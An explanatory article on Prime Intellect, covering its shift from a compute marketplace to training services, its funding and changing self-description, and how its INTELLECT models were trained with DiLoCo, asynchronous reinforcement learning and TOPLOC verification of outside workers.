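# Prime Intellect and the Decentralized Training of Open AI Models

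## What is Prime Intellect, and how has its business changed?

Prime Intellect is a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, sells tools for training AI models, and publishes its own models. Its chief executive, Vincent Weisser, and its chief technology officer, Johannes Hagemann, set out to build open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) by pooling computers around the world. The company is known for its INTELLECT series of language models. It trained INTELLECT-1 across three continents and used volunteers' machines for part of the work on INTELLECT-2, but trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster. Its income, however, comes from renting out chips and, increasingly, from selling services to companies that want to train and run their own models.

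Sacra, a research site on private companies, and Menlo Ventures, one of Prime Intellect's investors, both give 2023 as the founding year. But in *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a February 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weisser said the first product launched "2 or 3 months into the company creation". A test version of that product was running by April 22, 2024, so by his account the company was probably founded around the start of that year.

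That day in April, Prime Intellect (2024) published a four-step "Masterplan". The company would first gather computing power from many suppliers into one marketplace, then write software for training a model across different kinds of machines in different places. Next, it would train open models with outside contributors. Finally, it would launch a "decentralized protocol for collective ownership of AI models", on the way to "aligned AGI that benefits all of humanity".

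Prime Intellect's founders wanted open-source AGI to be jointly owned as well as freely available. People who contributed computing power, money or code would own part of the resulting model and share in its earnings, and each new model would build on earlier ones, as open-source software does. Weisser told The Cognitive Revolution that the closest comparison was Ethereum, a blockchain network that a foundation supports and anyone may copy or modify. He wanted a similar foundation to hand out grants, although Prime Intellect itself is an ordinary Delaware corporation. The founders made these plans because they feared that a few companies and states would end up controlling the most capable AI.

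The two men had experience with different parts of this idea. According to a Prime Intellect press release (2024), Weisser had helped start VitaDAO, an online collective that funds aging research, and had led product and AI work at Molecule, a platform for intellectual property in drug development. Hagemann had built software for training models across many chips at Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer.

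### Why large models usually grow up in one building

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them. Most of the arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are the data-center GPUs that come up most often in Prime Intellect's history. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its skills and behavior, either with worked examples or with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model has open weights, and other people can use it as the base model for their own post-training.

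The speed of communication between GPUs limits where a model can be trained. In the simplest way to divide the work, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch of text. After every step, the groups have to average their proposed changes to the weights before any of them can continue. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each group's changes take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can send them in under two seconds, but a one-gigabit office connection needs almost three minutes, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Developers of larger models also split the model itself across GPUs, which then have to exchange intermediate results during each step. For these reasons, developers usually use centralized training, in which all the GPUs are in one cluster, in one place, connected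 by very fast links.

Distributed training spreads the job over several sites that a single developer controls. Hagemann told The Cognitive Revolution that the big technology companies were all looking into it, partly because no single site could draw ten gigawatts of electricity at the time, while several 500-megawatt sites were feasible. These companies can lay cables between their data centers, which by his estimate carry 40 to 100 gigabits per second. Decentralized training pools machines that belong to many independent owners, usually over the ordinary internet, where links are slower and a machine may drop out at any moment. Prime Intellect tends to use "distributed" for both arrangements, so readers who see the word in the title of an announcement cannot tell from it who owned the machines.

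### The compute marketplace

In 2024, Prime Intellect could sell access to chips, but neither kind of training was ready to sell. Weisser recalled in the Cognitive Revolution interview that every AI startup the founders talked to was struggling to find H100s. A startup that needed 1,000 GPUs for one training run typically had to sign a two-year contract, and some of these contracts cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

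Those contracts also created part of the supply, because a startup that has finished its training run but still has a year of GPU time to pay for has good reason to rent it out. Weisser listed such startups among the marketplace's sellers, along with large cloud companies, smaller clouds, individual data centers and a few billionaires who had bought H100s by the tens of thousands. The April 2024 test version drew on more than ten cloud providers, according to Prime Intellect's press release, and the company opened its "compute exchange" that July.

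The customers are startups, researchers and, later, larger companies. A customer can request one H100 or a thousand, and the platform searches suppliers' current stock and prices for the cheapest match. The customer then controls the rented machines through Prime Intellect's website, command line or programming interface, regardless of supplier. Before the marketplace existed, Weisser said, even two-person startups were writing their own software to query one cloud after another. He had told Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, that users would also rate each provider's speed and reliability, "like finding a flight or hotel". By early 2025, an H200 cost $1.49 an hour on the site.

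Under its marketplace model, Prime Intellect earns money when customers rent GPUs through it, and it does not have to buy the GPUs first. Weisser said in the podcast that the company was "more like Airbnb" than a hotel. He contrasted it with businesses such as CoreWeave, a cloud company that borrows billions of dollars to buy GPUs and uses them as security for the loans. Prime Intellect also planned to let unrented GPUs join its own training runs, with their owners receiving a reward for the otherwise idle hours.

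### From renting chips to training customers' models

Since 2025 the company has built further services on top of the rented GPUs. In the conference session *Local Models*, Abdallah, Weisser and colleagues (2026) presented these services as parts of one process. A customer turns a task from its own business into a training environment, which is a set of problems with a way of scoring the answers. Lab, the company's hosted training platform, then trains an open-weight base model in that environment with reinforcement learning. Hosted evaluations measure whether the model has improved. Sandboxes, which are isolated computers, let a model run code without affecting other systems. The customer can also have Prime Intellect run the finished model, a service called inference, either on reserved GPUs or on shared ones billed by use.

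Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public library of training environments, in August 2025. It introduced Lab in February 2026 and released it in May, three weeks before releasing hosted evaluations. Most of these dates come from the company's list of its own posts.

Ramp, which makes corporate spending software, is the most concrete example of how customers use these services. It used Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model that finds answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Opus at this task and ran 27% faster than Haiku, Anthropic's small, fast model, at a much lower cost. The result covers one narrow task chosen by a satisfied customer, but the service is meant for narrow tasks.

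Prime Agent, a coding agent that can direct many copies of itself, followed in August 2026. By October, users had downloaded it more than 300,000 times, according to *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026). The same post describes how the company had the agent rewrite its own program in the programming language Rust. Over two weeks, Prime Agent coordinated more than 2,000 agents in over 10,000 sandboxes. They used 200 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from Prime Inference, the company's service for running models. The agents ran on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, rather than one of Prime Intellect's own models.

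The company has also done research outside language and code. In January 2025 it released METAGENE-1, a model of genetic sequences that it developed with the Nucleic Acid Observatory and others to help detect pandemics early.

### Funding, customers and revenue

Prime Intellect's first investors came largely from the cryptocurrency world, which suited its plan to reward contributors through a blockchain protocol. Distributed Global and CoinFund, two firms that specialize in blockchain ventures, led a $5.5 million seed round in April 2024. Individual investors included Clem Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

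Founders Fund, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the next round in February 2025, which raised $15 million. Menlo Ventures and Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, also took part. The round brought total funding to about $20.5 million.

In July 2026 the company raised $130 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Axios, 2026), more than six times as much as in its first two rounds together. Radical Ventures led this third round, a Series A, and the investment arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell joined. A securities filing from the start of that month shows that nine investors had by then bought $82.5 million of an $85 million offering (edgar.tools, *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering*, 2026). The company's announcement does not explain the difference.

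Nvidia makes the chips that Prime Intellect's customers rent, and it now owns a stake in the company. Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack* also lists Nvidia as a customer. In June 2026 Prime Intellect joined the Nemotron Coalition, Nvidia's alliance for developing open models, and on the same day began offering post-training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 on Lab.

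When it announced its Series A, the company said it had over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualized revenue, which it had reached "in under a year". Annualized revenue projects a recent period, often a month, over twelve months, so the company may not have collected $100 million yet. Sacra lists GPU rentals, managed training, inference and sandboxes as the revenue sources. How much each brings in matters because a marketplace passes most of each rental fee on to the GPU's owner. The announcement does not break down revenue by source, and the company did not say whether the $100 million counts whole rental fees or only the part it keeps.

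### From "decentralized AI" to "self-improving agents"

The company's description of itself changed along with its products. In April 2024 it called itself an "open and decentralized AI platform and protocol". Ten months later, ChainCatcher's *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025) still described the company as building a "peer-to-peer protocol" for computation and intelligence. Phoenix Group's *Prime Intellect raises 15M in a funding round* used nearly the same words and linked to the company's announcement.

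That announcement, Prime Intellect's *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), is dated February 28, 2025, but it now describes a platform to "train, evaluate, and deploy agentic models" and does not mention a peer-to-peer protocol. It also promises hosted evaluations, which the company released in May 2026. Someone at the company most likely rewrote the post later, so it is poor evidence that Prime Intellect was already talking about a "superintelligence stack" in early 2025. In August 2025, a job advertisement on Sonara still described the company as building "the foundation for decentralized AI" and looking for people to work on "open-source AGI development".

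Prime Intellect was using the new terms regularly by the spring of 2026. It put "Open Superintelligence Stack" in the title of a March post and called Lab "the training platform for self-improving agents" when releasing it in May. A 2026 AI Council speaker profile of Weisser combines old and new terms, describing the company as "an open frontier AI lab and infrastructure platform for self-improving agents". Radical Ventures, the lead investor, was still using the phrase "decentralized infrastructure" on its *Prime Intellect* page in August 2026.

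Prime Intellect also changed what it meant by ownership. The Masterplan proposed collective ownership, with contributors from anywhere holding shares in common models. The Series A announcement doesn't mention the Masterplan's protocol or decentralized training. It invites customers to use their own data to train "frontier models you own" for their own products.

Prime Intellect has explained its newer business, but not why it changed its wording. In its Series A announcement, the company argues that pretraining concentrated advanced AI in a handful of labs. It says reinforcement learning "breaks that open" because a company can take an existing model, train it on the work its own product does, deploy it and use the feedback for the next round of training. According to Prime Intellect, only the infrastructure was missing, which it now sells. Will Brown, a researcher at the company, went further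 in a conversation with Sequoia Capital and predicted that most AI companies will want their own research lab. Weisser has linked the newer business to the original mission. AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser* summarizes his position that access to a model's weights means little while a few companies control the means of improving it. This argument is also a sales pitch, and Prime Intellect's revenue growth supports it only to the extent that the revenue comes from training rather than plain GPU rental.

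In October 2026, Palazzolo's article for The Information, *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, called the company a "neocloud", the industry's word for a young company that rents out computing power for AI, and described a very crowded market in which such firms struggle to stand out. The startup, Moondream, was founded in Seattle and makes models that interpret images. Prime Intellect wanted it largely for its technology for making models run faster, according to Bishop (2026), in *Prime Intellect acquires Moondream, a vision AI startup founded in Seattle*. Moondream's founders, Jay Allen and Vik Korrapati, both formerly of Amazon's cloud division, are to lead Prime Intellect's work on inference.

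## How was INTELLECT-1 trained across three continents?

INTELLECT-1 is a language model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect pretrained in the autumn of 2024 on machines in North America, Europe and Asia. The main obstacle was the slow network between them. Links between nodes inside a data center carry up to 3.2 terabits per second. INTELLECT-1's nodes, each a machine with eight H100 GPUs, had links of 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary training requires sending a 160-gigabit update after every step. At those speeds, each update would have taken between 40 seconds and more than five minutes, while the step itself needed only about 23 seconds of computing, so the GPUs would have been idle most of the time.

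Prime Intellect got around this by having the nodes share much less often and send fewer bits each time.

### DiLoCo: working alone, then averaging

The method for sharing less often came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted a technique that other researchers had developed for training one model on many phones without collecting the phones' data. DiLoCo is short for "Distributed Low-Communication", and one round of it works like this:

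1. Every node starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps. It uses AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights.)
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The result is its "pseudo-gradient". An ordinary gradient gives the direction for a single step, whereas a pseudo-gradient records how far the weights moved over the whole round.
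4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to take one "outer" step from the old weights. They all start the next round from the result.

Suppose a model had only one weight, which starts the round at 1.00, and two nodes finish with 0.90 and 0.94. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. INTELLECT-1 used an outer step size of 0.7, which here gives a new weight of 1.00 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.944. A step size of 1 would give 0.92, the plain average of the two nodes' results.

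The full method also uses Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to the current step, so a weight that keeps moving in the same direction moves in larger steps. Plain averaging did worse in DeepMind's experiments.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of up to 400 million parameters. In their main experiment, eight workers shared their results only once every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of data and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It rose by only 2.1% when every worker had a 50% chance of failing to deliver its update in each round. Going from eight workers to four halfway through training gave about the same final quality as going from four to eight.

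All the runs in DeepMind's comparison continued from a model that had already trained for 24,000 steps. *INTELLECT-1 Release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this made it impossible to tell how efficiently the eight workers had used their computing power.

### OpenDiLoCo and the choice of 100 steps

In July 2024, Prime Intellect published an open-source version of the method in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) and repeated the experiment from scratch with a model of 150 million parameters. DiLoCo was behind ordinary training for most of the run, but the two were practically equal by the end, with perplexities of 13.73 for DiLoCo and 13.68 for ordinary training.

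The performance loss from infrequent sharing was easier to see when the team moved up to 1.1 billion parameters and four workers. Ordinary training reached a perplexity of 10.52, while DiLoCo reached 10.76 when the workers shared every 125 steps and 11.14 when they shared every 500.

The team also ran the larger model on nodes in Canada, Finland and two US states, connected at 127 to 935 megabits per second. The nodes trained independently for about 67 minutes at a time, then spent about five minutes sharing their results, which took up 6.9% of training time. This showed the method worked over ordinary long-distance connections.

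INTELLECT-1 was about nine times larger again. Prime Intellect had the nodes share every 100 steps, which the technical report calls a conservative choice. The OpenDiLoCo results suggest it was conservative because sharing more often takes more time but protects the model's quality.

### Where the 400-fold saving comes from

Sharing updates every 100 steps instead of after every step cuts the traffic between nodes 100-fold. Prime Intellect also compressed the pseudo-gradients from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which cuts it another 4-fold, for a total reduction of 400-fold.

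An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so the software divides the range that contains nearly all the numbers (six standard deviations on either side of the mean) into 256 equal buckets. A node sends the bucket for each number, and the receiving node fills in that bucket's average value. It adds the values in 32 bits, because rounding each intermediate sum would introduce more errors. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that rounding to 8 bits does less harm here than it would to the weights themselves, since it affects only the changes made during a round.

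The technical report also mentions a saving of up to 2,000-fold, but that figure assumes that nodes share every 500 steps (500 × 4 = 2,000), which they did not do in this run. Prime Intellect explained in its launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, that the figure came from smaller-scale experiments. The 400-fold saving is relative to 32-bit numbers. Compared with the 160-gigabit update described above, which uses 16-bit numbers, the saving is 200-fold.

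### The run itself

Training began on October 10, 2024, and took 42 days. The model, which follows the design of Meta's Llama 3, processed 1 trillion tokens of text and code, more than half of them from a collection of educational web pages. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the computation used at about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or arithmetic operations.

Thirty contributors provided the computing power, including companies such as Hugging Face, Arcee AI and SemiAnalysis, and individuals whom the acknowledgements list only by online names. The run started with 4 nodes and had at most 14 at once, or 112 H100s. Prime Intellect could not know how much computing power people would give, so it chose a training schedule that let it decide during the run how long to train.

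The run was decentralized but not permissionless. In the launch announcement, Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute through its platform and promised that using one's own hardware would become easier later. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, who have since trained a larger model with open participation, classify INTELLECT-1 as limited to approved participants.

Jaghouar and colleagues measured how much of the time the nodes spent computing rather than communicating, which they call compute utilization:

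| Location of the nodes | Computing per round | Sharing per round (median) | Compute utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States only | 38 minutes | 103 seconds | 95.7% |
| United States and Europe | 38 minutes | 382 seconds | 85.6% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 38 minutes | 469 seconds | 83.0% |

The last figure matches the timings apart from rounding, since 38 minutes is 2,280 seconds and 2,280 / (2,280 + 469) is 82.9%. The technical report also gives communication as 2–10% of total training time, which fits the American nodes, but the table implies 17% for the global setup. The launch announcement had given even more optimistic figures of 98% utilization and less than a minute of sharing per round.

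Long-distance links were unpredictable as well as slow, and some global exchanges took twice as long as the median. The nodes passed their data around a ring, so the slowest link delayed the whole exchange. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the connections and searched for the order of nodes that made the slowest link as fast as possible. The company connected all the nodes through a virtual private network, which its communication software required. The network was a bottleneck between continents, so some of the delay came from the software rather than from distance.

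### How nodes joined and left

The training software, PRIME, had to keep the run going as nodes joined and left. It split the model across the eight GPUs within each node, which have fast connections to each other, and used DiLoCo between nodes. Every node therefore held a complete copy of the model, and no part of it was lost when a node left.

Each node sent a "heartbeat" signal every two seconds. If a node sent none for six seconds, PRIME removed it from the group. A node leaving on purpose sent a final "deathrattle" message so that the others did not have to wait for the timeout. If a node failed while the group was sharing results, the remaining nodes tried again without it.

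A new node first had to download the current model from another node. PRIME could do this while the other nodes kept training, in which case the new node skipped the current round and contributed a pseudo-gradient of zero at the end of it. This worked, but error jumped slightly during new nodes' first steps, so Prime Intellect decided to pause the whole run during each download instead. Each pause lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and new nodes joined only every few days.

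At one point, 4 of the 12 active nodes dropped out at once. Jaghouar and colleagues found that a loss on this scale could make training unstable, and they chose to resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. They do not give a precise cause. The dropout removed a third of the data behind each average between one round and the next, which makes the average noisier, while the outer step still carried momentum from the larger group. But DeepMind had trained small models through a planned cut from eight workers to four without such trouble, so having fewer nodes may not have been the only cause.

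Another possible explanation lies in the software. Each of a node's eight GPUs exchanged its slice of the model with the matching GPUs on other nodes through a separate communication group. If only some of these groups detected a failure, processes on the same machine could have different records of which nodes were still present. The developers listed this as an unsolved problem.

The utilization figures do not include such interruptions. The final fifth of training began at around step 74,700, which implies about 93,000 steps in total, or 930 rounds. Even at the pace of the global setup, 930 rounds would take about 30 days, but the run took 42. Pauses for new nodes would explain about a day of the difference. Restarts and repairs may explain more, but the technical report does not break down the extra time.

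### How good was the model?

INTELLECT-1 was roughly as good as an open model from early 2023, and worse than the better open models of its size. The technical report compares it with models that other developers had trained in ordinary clusters, including several from Meta:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
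| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 | 82.6 | 59.8 |

MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing would score about 25. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a short text, and ARC-Challenge contains school science questions. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, INTELLECT-1 scored 8.1 and LLaMA-7B scored 9.7.

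The fairest comparison in the table is with the two first-generation LLaMA models, one somewhat smaller than INTELLECT-1 and one somewhat larger, which trained on the same number of tokens. INTELLECT-1's MMLU score is between theirs but closer to the smaller model's, and its HellaSwag score is below both. Before the benchmark results came out, The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents* predicted that INTELLECT-1 would probably not match even smaller open models. LLaMA2-7B did beat it on all three tests, although with twice as much training data. Lidin and colleagues later retested both models without worked examples and found a similar gap on MMLU, where INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 and LLaMA2-7B scored 41.7.

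None of these comparisons shows how much quality the model lost through decentralized training, because the LLaMA models were trained on different data, and data alone can shift such scores by several points. Prime Intellect wrote in *INTELLECT-1 Release*, its announcement of the finished model, that its method delivered "comparable performance" to ordinary training at this scale. Testing that claim would have required training the same model on the same data in a single cluster, which was not done.

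Smaller and later experiments give some idea of how infrequent sharing affects training. According to an estimate in the LessWrong post, based on OpenDiLoCo's charts, the 1.1-billion-parameter model needed about 20% more computation to match ordinary training when its nodes shared every 125 steps. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) at Google ran a controlled comparison, training 10-billion-parameter models with DiLoCo and with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. DiLoCo's prediction error was 0.29% higher than that of ordinary training with four copies of the model sharing every 30 steps, and slightly lower with two copies.

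In the same experiments, the gap shrank as models grew but widened with more copies. With eight copies, the error was 3.9% higher for the smallest model and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one node to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. INTELLECT-1 had up to 14 nodes and shared updates less often than Google's models, so it probably lost more than 0.29%, but nobody has measured how much.

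The chat version of INTELLECT-1 is weaker evidence about decentralized training because its training also drew on a much larger model. Prime Intellect released it on November 29, 2024, under a license that permits commercial use. Its model card, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT 1 Instruct* (2024), credits the post-training to Arcee AI, a company that specializes in such work. Arcee trained the model on worked examples and human preferences, and merged the best versions. It also used the probabilities that the larger model, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, assigned to each possible next token. INTELLECT-1 could learn from these directly because both models divide text into tokens in the same way.

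After post-training, the MMLU score rose from 37.5 to 49.9 and the GSM8K score from 8.1 to 38.6, slightly above the 37.2 of Meta's LLaMA2-13B-chat. The technical report does not separate the effect of Llama's outputs from that of the other training. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta had trained the Llama 3 series on 16,000 H100s in a single data center.

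## How did reinforcement learning change the method in INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3?

In 2025 Prime Intellect switched from pretraining its own model to improving other developers' models with reinforcement learning (RL). RL has two jobs that different machines can do. Some generate rollouts, which are the model's complete answers to practice problems, including its reasoning. Others use the scored rollouts to adjust the model's weights.

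Generating rollouts suits scattered machines because each machine needs only a copy of the model and some problems, and never has to contact the others. INTELLECT-1's nodes had to average their results every 100 steps, so one slow link delayed them all, whereas a slow rollout machine delivers fewer answers. Rollout machines also need less memory than training machines because they run the model without adjusting it.

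Most of the computing in RL goes into this job. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) puts its share at 80 to 84% of the GPUs in recent large runs.

Prime Intellect also used contributors' machines to generate data for later training. In February 2025, the machines ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to produce two million reasoning traces for SYNTHETIC-1, and SYNTHETIC-2 added four million that July, according to the company's list of posts.

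### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. It has 32 billion parameters and started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set contained 259,000 math problems and 26,000 programming problems, all with answers that software could check. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a cycle with five steps:

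1. A central cluster updates the weights.
2. Relay servers send the new weights to the outside workers. The file is 62 gigabytes, and sending it took 14 minutes on average.
3. The workers generate 16 answers to each problem they receive and upload them with a proof of how they produced them.
4. Validators check the uploads. If an upload fails, the system penalizes the worker and removes it from the pool.
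5. The cluster trains on the accepted answers, 4,096 at a time.

The steps overlap, which makes this asynchronous RL. While the workers generate answers, the cluster trains on an earlier batch, so the answers it receives come from weights that are two or more steps old. In the main run, sending out new weights took about 14 minutes, and generating and checking a full batch took about 29 more, for a total of about 43. Two training steps took about 42 minutes, so a two-step delay was just enough to keep the cluster busy.

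Answers generated with old weights could be less useful for training. Before the run, the team compared asynchronous with ordinary RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that rewards rose equally fast with delays of up to four steps.

The relay system, SHARDCAST, cuts the weights into pieces so that workers can start downloading before a relay has the whole file. Workers spread their requests over several relays to avoid overloading the fastest one. After downloading, each worker compares the file's digital fingerprint with the one the cluster published. If they differ, the worker waits for the next version, since a second download would probably arrive too late to be useful.

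Only rollout generation was permissionless. Anyone could install the worker software, which checked the machine's hardware and connection, registered it on a blockchain ledger and waited for an automatic invitation. Prime Intellect kept control of the training cluster, the validators, the relays and the orchestrator, the program that assigns work. It chose not to let workers share the weights with one another because this would have revealed their IP addresses and exposed them to attack. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors of computing power, two of whom appear to have co-written the technical report.

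### Learning from 16 answers to one problem

The cluster adjusted the weights with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with other answers to the same problem. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an "advantage" of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

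If all 16 answers are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. The same happens if all are wrong. Prime Intellect dropped such groups and collected more rollouts until it had a full batch. The extra rollouts raised the outside workers' share of the computing to about 4.5 times the training cluster's.

GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, but the standard limit does not apply when a token in a below-average answer has become more likely. If such a token is 100 times as likely as before and its answer has an advantage of −0.25, it adds −25 to the quantity that training tries to maximize. A few tokens like this can destabilize a run. Prime Intellect capped the ratio of the new probability to the old one at 4, which turns −25 into −1. This made training much more stable, but the larger models still tended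 to collapse if training went on for long enough.

### Checking a stranger's work

A worker could save money by secretly running a smaller or more heavily compressed model. Cryptographic proofs can rule this out in principle, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) calculates that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

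TOPLOC, Prime Intellect's alternative, relies on activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to each token. For every 32 new tokens, the worker records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, along with their positions. Just as two points determine a line, these 128 points determine a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The worker sends the coefficients and a number needed to decode them as the proof. At two bytes each, they take up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations.

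The validator feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the correct model, recomputes the activations and compares them with the proof. Generating an answer requires a separate pass through the model for each token, but the validator already has the text and can process all the tokens in one pass, which can make checking up to 100 times faster.

The two sets of activations never match exactly because different GPUs round numbers differently, so the validator accepts small differences. TOPLOC uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. In tests on three models, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

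A valid proof shows that the worker ran the right model over the text, but not that this model generated the text. A worker could generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once to produce the proof. The validators therefore also checked each token's probability under the large model, since text from another model contains too many low-probability tokens.

Other checks dealt with simpler ways to cheat. To stop workers from cutting answers short, validators accepted an answer only if it had reached the maximum length or the model gave the end-of-text token a probability above 10%. The software assigned problems using a formula based on each worker's address and the current step, so workers could not pick easy ones. Validators checked a random sample of uploads, and workers did not know which ones.

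### A working network and a small gain

INTELLECT-2 scored slightly higher than its base model in math and programming, and lower at following instructions:

| Benchmark | What it tests | INTELLECT-2 | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math | 78.8 | 76.6 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition math | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 67.8 | 66.1 | 64.1 |
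| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 66.8 | 66.3 | 71.6 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 81.5 | 83.4 | 82.7 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, more than the gain on either test. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small improvement to the large amount of RL already in QwQ-32B's training. They suspect that this earlier RL also made QwQ-32B less stable to train than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained model. The drop on IFEval probably comes from training only on math and programming.

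Prime Intellect failed at a second goal, which was to let users set how long the model thinks. Each training prompt specified a target number of tokens, between 2,000 and 10,000 in the main run. The reward fell by 0.0003 points for every token above or below the target, so an answer that was 1,000 tokens off lost 0.3 points. The penalties shrank much more slowly than they had with smaller models, and the run ended before the model had learned to keep to the target.

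The evidence that the infrastructure worked is stronger. For two weeks, a changing group of outside machines did most of the computing and delivered checked rollouts fast enough that the training GPUs were rarely idle. But the team compared asynchronous with ordinary RL only on a much smaller model, so it is unclear whether a single cluster would have produced a better INTELLECT-2.

### INTELLECT-3 moves into one cluster

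Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, in a single cluster of 512 H200s with links of 400 gigabits per second, using no outside workers. The work took two months, including experiments. The base model was Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, a "mixture of experts" that uses about 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learned from worked examples, many of them written by DeepSeek-R1. It then went through reinforcement learning on 60 of the cluster's 64 nodes, with 44 generating rollouts and 16 training the model. As in INTELLECT-2, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems per step, and the software discarded groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong.

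INTELLECT-3 also kept asynchronous RL. Prime Intellect's release announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, describes the company's training software, prime-rl, as "async-only" and traces that choice to INTELLECT-2. The new version of prime-rl could replace the model's weights partway through an answer. Generation paused briefly and continued with the new weights, so several versions of the model might write parts of the same answer. The software discarded answers that more than eight versions had worked on. A training step usually took 25 minutes, but it took more than twice as long without these mid-answer updates.

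Neither the technical report nor the announcement explains why Prime Intellect stopped using outside workers. Senghaas and colleagues say they needed fast connections because the slowest one limits training across many GPUs, but that limit does not apply to rollout generation. They also say the rollout part of prime-rl could run across several clusters.

The model's size is one possible reason. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 212 gigabytes. Sending them at INTELLECT-2's average speed would have taken 48 minutes, almost as long as two training steps.

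The tasks had also become harder to run safely on strangers' machines. INTELLECT-2's workers used their own machines to run code that the model wrote, and the team warned that more complex programming tasks would need stronger isolation. INTELLECT-3 trained on such tasks, including fixing problems in real software projects. Its programming exercises alone used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once. Finally, the first stage of training used all 512 GPUs together, so Prime Intellect already had a suitable cluster when RL began.

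### New methods for using outside workers

Other researchers found a way to send out new weights using much less data. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of the weights that workers use stay the same from one RL step to the next. Workers store weights as 16-bit numbers, which cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and a typical RL step moves it by about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, in which small changes add up, and sends a weight only when its 16-bit value changes.

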